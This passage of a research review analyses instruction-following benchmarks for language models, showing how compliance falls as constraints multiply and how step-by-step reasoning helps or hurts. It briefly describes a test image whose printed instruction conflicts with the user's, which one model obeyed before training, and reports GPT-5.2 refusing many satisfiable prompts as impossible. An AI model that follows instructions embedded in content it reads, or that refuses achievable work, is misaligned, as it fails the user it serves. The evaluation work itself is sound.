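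Models do not seem to have mastered the 58 types, because they often fail to satisfy them in new settings. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 54 of the types into 1,245 new conversations, each with four to ten user messages and one to three constraints. They kept a conversation only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, so every task is achievable. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the conversations, and the average was 25.1%. Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 76.5 on IFBench, passed 22.3% without reasoning and 37.6% with it.

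This is a reason not to read a high IFBench score as mastery of its constraint types, but it does not prove that models were trained specifically on them. ComplexIF often has more constraints per task than IFBench, and Xu and colleagues adjusted its mix so that a few common types would not dominate. The extra constraints cannot explain all of the difficulty, because some models passed as few as 16% of the tasks with only one constraint. The conversational format may also make the tasks harder. Pass rates did not detectably change between four and ten turns, but the study has no single-turn version for comparison.

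Researchers could settle the question here too by randomly splitting a new pool of constraints, publishing one half and keeping the other secret. Any gap that later opened between scores on the two halves would measure the effect of targeted training.

### Rewording the prompt

Instructions can be new to a model in ways other than constraint type. Inverse IFEval uses instructions that contradict habits learned in training, and other benchmarks change the wording, the number of turns, the language or the medium.

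Dong and colleagues made IFEval++ by adding nine variants to each IFEval prompt. Reliable@10 is the share of prompts for which a model passed all ten versions. The middle columns below show how often a model passed the original and all three variants of one type.

| Model | Original only | Rephrased | Extra constraint | Changed number or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
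| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Rephrasing did the least harm, as one would expect, since a response that was acceptable under the original wording would still pass. Adding a constraint did more harm, even though it was compatible with the rest of the prompt and the verifiers did not check it.

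These results also show that GPT-5's high IFEval score doesn't depend on having seen the exact prompts. It passed both the original prompt and a variant with a changed number or task 93.7% of the time. It therefore passes such variants at least 93.7% of the time, at most 2.2 points below its score on the originals. But it may still have overfitted to the 25 constraint types, which the variants share.

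Training on similar prompts helped here too. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of IFEval's prompts, and its reliable@10 score rose above 45% after 200 training steps. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered the score.

### Several turns

In IFBench's second setting, the user makes a request, the model answers, and the user then asks for a rewrite that satisfies a constraint. After ordinary IF-RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 when the constraint came with the request and 71.7 when it came afterwards. The difficulty of a constraint type therefore depends on the setting. A rewrite is probably easier because the model already has a draft and mainly has to change its form.

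Training only on rewrites lowered the model's ordinary IFBench score from 45.9 to 34.7. Training on a mixture raised it to 54.8, and the score on rewrites was 72.9. So the model's ability to follow constraints depends partly on the form of the tasks it practises, and more varied practice can reduce that dependence.

Longer conversations are harder because the user can keep changing the constraints. Multi-IF, from 2024, extends IFEval's prompts to three turns in several languages. In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed the fixed limit on turns with a benchmark called EvolIF, which starts from IFEval's 541 topics. A simulated user adds, removes and changes constraints, moves to new topics and returns to old ones. Programs check nine groups of constraints, and a language model judges the other three. Each of the 150 conversations continues until the model fails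 three turns in a row, which represents the user losing patience.

GPT-5 led the ten models tested, averaging 19.3 turns per conversation. On the main score, which Jia and colleagues call stability, it got 66.4%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 60.8% and MiniMax-M2 at 54.5%. Stability is the share of turns in each conversation in which the model satisfied every constraint, averaged across conversations. Short conversations, which end soon after the model starts failing, therefore count as much as long ones. When all turns are pooled, GPT-5's share rises to 72.9%.

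That is still far below its 95.9% on IFEval, and the failures came in runs. If GPT-5 had failed each turn independently with a probability of 27%, it would have taken about 68 turns on average to fail three in a row, rather than the 19 it took. This is probably because constraints carry over from one turn to the next, so a model that cannot satisfy one keeps failing until the user changes it.

People seem to be good at following instructions spread over a conversation. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), an earlier benchmark that uses images in multi-turn conversations, human writers followed an average of 94% of the instructions at each turn.

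### Other languages and images

A verifier written for English may not work in another language. Dussolle and colleagues therefore included constraints specific to French, Japanese and Spanish in M-IFEval, as well as general ones. The performance of the eight models they tested varied widely between languages and types of instruction, so an English score is an unreliable guide to performance in other languages.

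In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested models on images with instructions in Chinese and English. Their verifiers count words in English but characters in Chinese, and apply rules about capital letters only to English. The benchmark has 1,279 prompts with an average of three constraints each, and the score is the average share of constraints satisfied. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about the same in both languages, with 79.0 in Chinese and 78.6 in English.

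Some of the images contain a printed instruction that conflicts with the user's. In one, the printed instruction is to classify a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral, while the user asks only for a transcription. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "Negative" before training and transcribed the text afterwards.

Training Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on 13,547 similar prompts raised its score on MM-IFEval-Pro from 78.7 to 89.3, but the gains elsewhere were much smaller.

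| Benchmark | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IFEval-Pro | 78.7 | 89.3 | 50% |
| IFEval, text only | 83.9 | 86.7 | 17% |
| MIA-Bench, images | 84.9 | 86.5 | 11% |
| MM-IFEval, images | 58.7 | 61.7 | 7% |

Xiao and colleagues describe their results as effective transfer. The largest gain was on MM-IFEval-Pro, whose training and test prompts came from the same process and cover the same range of constraints, so it was again on kinds of constraint the model had practised. The other three scores also rose, but the gain on IFEval is small enough to be chance.

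## What happens when many constraints must hold at once?

No IFEval prompt has more than three constraints, but a company's style guide can contain a dozen rules. Mariya Vasileva tested 15 models for *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. GPT-5.2, which scored 94.8% on IFEval, satisfied every constraint in fewer than half of its responses once a prompt had two. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, fell below half at seven constraints. Results from other tests look far more favourable. In one, OpenAI's o3 included 98% of 250 required words in a single business report.

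### How small failure rates compound

The formula that nearly reproduced the IFEval scores of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S extends to any number of constraints. If each of k constraints holds independently with probability p, all k hold with probability pᵏ.

| Success on each constraint | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
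| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Small differences between models therefore grow with the number of constraints. A model that satisfies a single constraint 99% of the time is only 4 points ahead of one that does so 95% of the time, but the gap is about 30 points when ten constraints must all hold.

With more than a few constraints, the formula may underestimate how often a response satisfies all of them, because failures can cluster in the same responses. It may also overestimate this rate, because p can fall as the list grows.

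### Up to ten constraints on the same request

IFEval's three-constraint prompts have different requests from its one-constraint prompts, so a lower score on the three-constraint prompts could reflect harder requests. Harada and colleagues avoided this problem in ManyIFEval by writing ten versions of each of 216 requests, with one to ten compatible constraints. The table gives percentages.

| Model | One constraint | All of 5 | All of 10 | Each of 10, on average |
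|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 100 | 90 | 78 | 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 72 | 48 | 93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96 | 71 | 39 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 71 | 38 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 57 | 21 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 63 | 19 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 37 | 4 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 40 | 2 | 75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 8 | 0 | 55 |

GPT-4o satisfied a single constraint 94% of the time. At that rate, it would have satisfied ten constraints at once in 54% of its responses, but it did so in only 21%. This is because its success rate on each constraint fell to 85% when there were ten, and 0.85¹⁰ is 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on each constraint fell only from 95% to 93%, and 0.93¹⁰ is 48%, the same rate Harada and colleagues observed for all ten together.

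These differences barely show in IFEval scores. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B all score between 84% and 86%, but with ten constraints Qwen2.5-72B passed a tenth as many prompts as the other two. Size also predicts performance poorly across model families. Gemma 2 improved a great deal between 2B and 9B, but with ten constraints the 9B model did about as badly as Qwen2.5-72B, which has eight times as many parameters.

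Harada and colleagues ran a similar test on code, with up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's joint success fell from 96% with one rule to 1% with all six. It still satisfied 80% of the individual rules, which would give 26% joint success if the rules were equally hard and independent. Most of the drop came from one rule, a 79-character limit on line length. Sonnet met that limit 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time when all six applied, and joint success can't exceed success on the hardest rule. The programs still passed their functional tests about as often as before.

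### Can short prompts predict long ones?

Nobody can test every combination of constraints, so Harada and colleagues looked for ways to predict joint success from a sample. They measured the prediction error on requests outside the sample and, with five constraints, on new combinations as well.

| Method | Average error at 5 constraints | At 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each constraint's success rate when it appears alone | 21 points | 34 points |
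| Multiply each constraint's success rate when it appears with the others | 4 points | 2 points |
| Logistic regression on the number of constraints | 4 points | 2 points |

The first row fails because constraints get harder in company. The second works well, but it requires someone to have already tested the model with that many constraints. Logistic regression is simpler. It fits a curve of the form

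ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · n,

where P is the probability that all n constraints hold, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The curve ignores which constraints are in the prompt, yet about 500 prompts are enough to fit it.

A curve fitted to a model's compliance rates is much less reliable for prompts with more constraints than those it was fitted to. A curve fitted to prompts with up to nine constraints predicted the result at ten with an average error of 3 points, but the error was 15 points when the curve was fitted to prompts with only up to five. A developer who tests only prompts with few constraints could therefore badly misjudge how a model will handle prompts with many.

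### Twelve constraints of many kinds

Vasileva used a more varied and harder set of 36 constraint types, including exact word counts, banned letters, sentences in alphabetical order and small logic puzzles. A program combined one to twelve constraints with a topic and discarded combinations it could identify as impossible. For example, a prompt with four constraints might ask for a short essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, never uses the letter "e", contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Each model received about 4,100 prompts that a response could satisfy, and verifiers graded every constraint.

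Averaged over the 15 models, the success rate on each constraint was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1),

where k is the number of constraints in the prompt. Each extra constraint therefore removed about 8% of the remaining success rate. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the averages for nine to twelve with a typical error of only 0.2 points. At eight constraints it gives 41%. The models satisfied all eight in 5.7% of responses, and all twelve in 1.4%.

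The table shows the number of constraints at which each model's joint success first fell below 50%, and its scores over all satisfiable prompts.

| Model | Below 50% at | Prompt-level accuracy | Instruction-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 49.6 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 39.4 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 31.6 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 24.1 | 56.6 |
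| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 | 23.2 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 18.8 | 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 17.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 15.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12.6 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 12.4 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2 | 11.3 | 42.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 7.2 | 15.5 |

Vasileva writes that reliable performance breaks down beyond five or six constraints. That describes only the two best models, and only if a 50% success rate counts as reliable.

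Llama 3.1 405B passed 12.4% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 70B passed 11.6%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The larger model had a real advantage on single constraints (62% against 56%), but at twelve constraints it led by only one point per constraint. By contrast, GPT-5.5 passed more than three times as many prompts as GPT-5.2.

As prompts included more constraints, compliance fell much further for some types than for others. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% of the time across all prompts. By the same comparison, the rate at which they wrote the required number of paragraphs fell from 100% to 40%. Vasileva estimates that compliance declines twice as fast for structural and ordering constraints as for constraints on which words or letters appear. It tended to fall most for constraints that models often nearly satisfied. For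 instance, when no word could appear twice, responses scored 79% on a scale that gives partial credit, but only 28% passed. Vasileva interprets this to mean that the models understand such rules but fail to follow them throughout the response.

The number of constraints matters even when each is easy. Vasileva sorted prompts into thirds by the difficulty of their constraints. With one constraint, models passed 94% of the easiest third and 44% of the hardest. With nine to twelve constraints, they passed about 1.5% of each third. However, prompts with twelve constraints are an unusual sample, because the program that drew the combinations rejected about 98% of those with twelve.

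### Why does multiplying the average give the wrong answer?

The observed joint success rate of 5.7% is far higher than 41% raised to the eighth power, which is less than 0.1%. The main reason is that 41% is an average over very unequal models. Suppose one model satisfies each constraint 90% of the time and another 10%. Their average is 50%, and 0.5⁸ is 0.4%. But the better model satisfies all eight constraints 43% of the time, so the pair's average joint success rate is about 22%.

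Applying the formula to each of Vasileva's 15 models separately and then averaging raises the prediction from under 0.1% to 1.5%. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that. The rest of the difference must come from variation between prompts, since some combine eight easy constraints, and from failures that occur together. For example, a model that refuses a prompt usually fails most of its constraints.

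GPT-5.5's results show the same effect. Given six constraints per prompt, it satisfied 85.8% of the constraints. If its failures were independent and its prompts equally hard, it would have satisfied all six on 40% of prompts, but it did so on at least 50%.

This qualifies one of Vasileva's main conclusions, that failures are nearly independent. That conclusion is based on 601 pairs of constraints, for which the correlation between failures averaged only 0.067. A correlation of 0 would mean that failing one constraint doesn't change the chance of failing the other. The few high values, around 0.5, mostly involved constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a response with the wrong number of sentences also fails a constraint that the first letters of its sentences spell a given five-letter word. But correlations too small to matter for two constraints can add up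 over six or eight.

Vasileva also reports that, with a single constraint, joint success is 26 points higher than the prediction from independence. This gap cannot be a benefit of combining constraints, because there is only one. It apparently arises because the prediction uses each constraint's average success rate over prompts of all lengths, which is much lower than its success rate when it is the only constraint. Vasileva calls the pattern an artefact of base rates.

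Vasileva found almost no pairs in which satisfying one constraint made the other harder, and concluded that a better choice of constraints would not prevent the decline. But the program had already removed the pairs that conflict outright. Milder conflicts do occur in ordinary writing tasks. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, tested seven models on marketing emails, reviews and similar texts with up to 20 constraints. For nearly all the models, responses that used the required keywords tended to miss a readability target, presumably because the keywords were long or technical.

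### How much of the decline comes from the scoring?

Vasileva instructs the model to put its final answer between two tags, and the verifiers check only the text between them. This prevents remarks such as "Note: I avoided the letter j" from making an otherwise correct response fail. An audit of an earlier version with 30 constraint types found errors in 10% of the reported failures, most of them caused by such remarks.

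The remedy created a new problem because some models often left out the tags. Twelve models used them in at least 90% of their responses, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47%, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. If the tags were missing, the verifiers graded the entire response, including any reasoning the model had written out, and this could break many constraints at once. Leaving out the tags is also a failure to follow instructions, but the test was not built to measure it.

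It also distorts comparisons between the two accuracy columns. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 22.4% on both. Vasileva attributes this to missing tags, which make a response fail as a whole, so the equal scores may not mean that the model found it no harder to satisfy every constraint at once. The averages are also weighted differently, because instruction-level accuracy counts a prompt with twelve constraints twelve times, while prompt-level accuracy counts it once.

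Output limits affected some models as well. Most could write up to 4,096 tokens, reasoning included, but Claude Opus 4.7 was allowed 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. In a later experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three when it had a larger limit. Refusals lowered other scores. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, so GPT-5.2's poor result partly reflects a tendency to declare difficult prompts impossible.

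These problems make the ranking unreliable, especially for models that write long reasoning, but they do not fully account for the decline. The two Llama 3.1 models always used the tags and refused fewer than 1% of the prompts they failed, but still fell below 50% at two constraints.

### Hundreds of keywords

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested far more constraints at once, all of one type. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes every exact word on a list of 10 to 500 words taken from American companies' annual filings. They ran 20 models five times at each list length. The score is the average percentage of the required words that appear in the report.

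| Model | 10 words | 100 | 250 | 500 | Shape of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 | threshold |
| o3, high reasoning | 100.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 | threshold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 | linear |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 | linear |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 | exponential |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 | exponential |
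| Llama 4 Scout | 100.0 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 | exponential |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three patterns of decline. The two best models, both reasoning models, stayed nearly perfect until at least about 150 words and then dropped. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. Weaker models dropped steeply at first and then levelled off at a low score.

"Exponential" may be a misleading name for the last shape. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 words when the prompt required 50, and 42 or 43 when it required 100, 250 or 500. Its percentage fell because the list grew while the number of words it included barely changed. Its response time was also nearly constant, so it probably wrote reports of similar length each time. Some of the words would appear by chance in any business report.

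Within OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, larger models included more of the required words. With 100 required words, the full model included 95%, mini 80% and nano 52%. With 500, they included 49%, 27% and 16%. Size was not the only factor, since the small GPT-4.1 mini beat the older GPT-4o at every list length.

The scores leave out some of the worst responses, because Jaroslawicz and colleagues reran a prompt if the model refused, only listed the words or wrote an incoherent report. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so 68.9% is unlikely to be the limit today.

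### Why can a model handle 100 keywords but not seven mixed constraints?

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. Jaroslawicz and colleagues give credit for each required word, while prompt-level accuracy requires every constraint to hold. If o3's failures were independent, its 97.8% score with 250 required words would mean that about 0.4% of its reports included all 250. But its 99.6% score with 50 required words would mean that 82% of its reports included all 50, so the scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

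Keywords are also unusually easy to combine, because adding "dividend" to a report does not remove "revenue". Vasileva's constraints often apply to the same text, so an edit that satisfies one can violate another. Suppose a response must have exactly 50 words in five sentences, each longer than the one before, and must include "solar" and "carbon". Inserting "carbon" can push the response past 50 words, and deleting another word to fix that can leave two sentences the same length.

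The difficulty of each constraint matters just as much. Vasileva adjusted the constraints in trials, aiming for a success rate between 20% and 80% when each appeared alone. The resulting average was 72%. At that rate, the chance of meeting all the constraints under the independence formula falls below 50% at three constraints, even if crowding has no further effect, compared with 35 constraints at an average of 98%.

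There is no fixed number of constraints that a model can follow. Vasileva notes that a limit of five or six is close to common estimates of human working memory, but doesn't claim a shared mechanism. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. On ManyIFEval's easier constraints, o3-mini satisfied all ten in 78% of its responses, and it is a much older model than GPT-5.5.

### Does it help to spread constraints across a document?

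A long document can have many constraints even if only a few apply to any one passage. *LIFT* sets constraints section by section, so it can test what happens when more of them apply to the same passage. Its scores are the weighted average share of constraints satisfied, so they run higher than all-or-nothing scores would. The table compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5 nano, a much weaker OpenAI model, on tasks with the fewest and the most constraints per section.

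| Document | GPT-5.5, fewest | GPT-5.5, most | GPT-5 nano, fewest | GPT-5 nano, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 97 | 93 | 71 | 47 |
| Long | 98 | 91 | 67 | 47 |

On the lightest tasks, both models scored close to 100, so the gap between them depends heavily on the load. Content constraints, which a language model judged, lowered GPT-5 nano's scores more than constraints a program could check.

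Constraints elsewhere in the document also lowered scores. When a section kept the same number of constraints but the rest of the document gained more, GPT-5 nano's score on that section fell by 5.5% with each step up in the benchmark's constraint density. GPT-5.5's score fell by 1.5% per step, and those of Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 fell by 0.4%. The best models can evidently handle sections more independently than weaker models can.

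GPT-5.5 lost its advantage over GPT-5 nano when constraints applied to the whole response. Both averaged 71 on such tasks, although these contain far fewer constraints. Even on tasks with at most ten constraints, all but one of the models compared did significantly worse when the constraints covered the whole response. This could mean that a constraint is harder to maintain over a longer text. But *LIFT* also acknowledges that its constraints can contradict one another, because nothing checks whether the final set is compatible. Contradictions are more likely when every constraint covers the same text, and no model can satisfy two constraints that contradict each other. That may be why the best score on these tasks was only 85.

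### Does the order of constraints matter?

The order of constraints matters little in short lists. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found that position explained less than 0.5% of the variation in success in lists of any length up to twelve. However, that analysis pooled 15 models. If some follow early constraints more often and others follow late ones more often, the effects could cancel out.

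Purpura and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were more likely to satisfy constraints near the start of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude models did better on those near the end. Nearly all the models did worse once a prompt had more than 15 constraints.

The preference for early constraints may be partly an artefact of how Purpura and colleagues calculated the success rate at each position. They used every prompt long enough to have that position, so the figure for position 1 includes prompts of all lengths, while the figure for position 18 includes only prompts with at least 18 constraints, which are harder overall. Later positions would look worse even if order had no effect. This flaw cannot explain why some models did better near the end.

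IFScale gives cleaner evidence of a preference for early items, because it compares the first and last thirds of the same list. With 100 required words, GPT-4.1 mini made 3.4 times as many errors in the last third as in the first. Across models, the imbalance was usually greatest at about 150 to 200 words. It shrank at 300 or more because models were missing words throughout the list, and most made at most 1.5 times as many errors in the last third as in the first. Putting the most important constraints first may therefore help with a long list, but probably less with a very long one.

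### What do planning, correction and retries recover?

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. One was telling the model to plan before writing, which made no consistent difference. With k constraints, the success rate on each constraint followed 90.2% × 0.952^(k − 1) with a plan and 93.0% × 0.948^(k − 1) without one, at the same output limit. Both formulas give 64% at eight constraints. Two of the models always wrote the plan and the third did so 56% of the time, so the result is not simply due to models ignoring the instruction.

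Asking models to check and revise their own responses helped the weakest model most. Prompt-level accuracy rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude Opus 4.7. A second pass can fix a response that narrowly fails, and less reliable models presumably produce more of those.

The largest gains came from generating five responses and counting the prompt as passed if any of them satisfied every constraint. This raised joint success by up to 22 to 24 points, so models could handle one or two more constraints before their success rate fell below 50%. In practice, a user would need a program to pick out the successful response, which is possible when the constraints are verifiable.

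Five attempts should have helped much more. If a model passes a prompt with probability p on each independent attempt, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If attempts were independent, a 20% success rate on one attempt would become a 67% chance of at least one success in five. On that assumption, Vasileva expected peak gains of 51 to 54 points, more than twice what the models achieved. Nearly all the responses were different, but a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again.

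## Does step-by-step reasoning help or hurt compliance?

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scores 64.4% on IFBench when it writes out its reasoning before answering and 36.2% when it does not. Two studies from May 2025 had reported that reasoning makes models worse at satisfying constraints. In newer IFEval tests of the same model with reasoning on and off, the total score changes only slightly, but reasoning improves compliance with some kinds of constraint and reduces it with others.

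### Mathematics problems with constraints attached

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, from primary school exercises to olympiad questions. Each problem comes with one to three constraints from a list of 15, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or ending with an exact phrase.

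| Model | All constraints satisfied | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.9 | 41.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.9 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 52.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 71.2 | 54.1 |

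Qwen3-14B had the highest compliance of all 23 models, and Qwen3-4B did slightly better than a 70B model. Constraints also made most models worse at mathematics. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that even self-evident constraints have this effect, and that fine-tuning on long reasoning seems to make a model more susceptible to it.

These scores can't show that reasoning lowers compliance, because every model in the comparison reasons. Fu and colleagues also point out that four of the weaker models rarely solved a problem and satisfied its constraints in the same response, and were more likely to do only one of the two. They interpret this as the models sacrificing one goal for the other, but unrelated failures would produce the same pattern. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the problems and complied on 28%, so by chance it would do both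 on 9%, only solve the problem on 23% and only comply on 19%.

The training experiments are better evidence. Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, using SFT on reasoning written by QwQ-32B, reinforcement learning, or both. The reward depended on whether answers were correct, not on whether they followed constraints. One version added a small bonus for separating the reasoning from the answer. The table shows compliance on MathIF and average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks for two of the models.

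| Training | 1.5B, compliance | 1.5B, mathematics | 7B, compliance | 7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 1.2 | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT | 7.9 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.9 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.5 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| The same, with the marking bonus | 11.0 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 24.8 |

The 7B model's compliance halved after SFT, a drop far too large to be due to chance. For the 1.5B model and the two models already specialised in mathematics, nearly all the changes were also drops, but every drop was within sampling error. None of the four models complied with more than 16% of the prompts before this training, so the experiment provides only weak evidence about how it would affect a model that already follows constraints well.

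Fu and colleagues also found that compliance fell as reasoning got longer. Difficulty may explain part of this, since harder problems need more reasoning and models followed constraints less often on them. But compliance also fell when the researchers forced a model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. They suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the answer, so they repeated the constraint just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

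### Ordinary models told to think first

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, compared the same models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse with the prompt, typically by about 6 points. The table shows instruction-level loose scores for seven models, including results for two of the remedies Li and colleagues tried.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, then self-review | Classifier chooses |
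|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.6 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 55.6 | 55.1 |

Most of these models had no special training in reasoning. Li and colleagues found much smaller drops where they could test trained reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2 in its own reasoning mode and 90.6 without it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3, and DeepSeek-V3, the related model without reasoning, scored 85.2. However, the training of the two DeepSeek models also differs in other ways.

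Li and colleagues read the responses in which reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning helped with valid JSON and with unusual demands, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model planned its content but missed a simple rule, or added something meant to be helpful, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

As a possible explanation, they measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. For each layer of the model, they took the average weight on the tokens that state the constraints, averaged it over all tokens of the answer, and compared the two runs:

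Δβ = β(no reasoning) − β(reasoning).

Δβ was usually positive, so the constraints received less attention after reasoning. Some of this drop is automatic, because the attention weights at each step must sum to 1 and reasoning adds tokens that take a share. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each would get 0.5%, but adding 600 tokens of reasoning would reduce that to 0.125%. The drop was larger when reasoning made compliance worse, which is more informative but still only a correlation. Li and colleagues also found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance, contrary to Fu and colleagues.

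They tried four remedies:

- **Worked examples in the prompt.** These helped some models but lowered the scores of five by more than 20 points.
- **Self-review.** The model checks its response and revises it if necessary. This improved the IFEval scores of 11 of the 14 models, but on ComplexBench, which has more complicated instructions, it lowered the scores of 10.
- **Letting the model decide whether to reason.** Models often chose to reason when it didn't help.
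- **Letting a separate classifier decide.** This gave the most consistent gains over always reasoning, but it requires training a classifier for each model.

Even with the classifier, most models scored lower on IFEval than they did without reasoning. Self-review was more useful for the stronger models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with it than without reasoning.

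### When the reward depends on the constraints

The main evidence from 2025 that reasoning helps comes from Pyatkin and colleagues' IF-RLVR experiments. In these, the pretrained models reasoned before answering, while the already tuned models kept their usual format.

| Model family | IFEval, pretrained with reasoning | IFEval, already tuned | IFBench, pretrained with reasoning | IFBench, already tuned |
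|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned version: Tülu 3) | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves generalization to new constraints. Their comparison cannot establish this because the reasoning models also had a different starting point and could write up to 10,240 tokens during training, compared with the standard 2,048. The improvement may have come from starting with a pretrained model, which may have fewer habits that compete with the constraints. The trained Qwen2.5 model scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, which rates response quality, so it was far from being a useful assistant. A fair test would train one starting model twice with the same reward and token limit, once with reasoning and once without.

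### One model with reasoning on and off

Many recent models let users turn reasoning on or off, so the two modes can be compared without retraining. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made this comparison on IFEval with Alibaba's Qwen3 models and Tencent's Hunyuan models. The verifiers checked only the final answer. The scores are prompt-level strict, and the last two columns give the share of prompts whose result changed.

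| Model | Off | On | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 70.6 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
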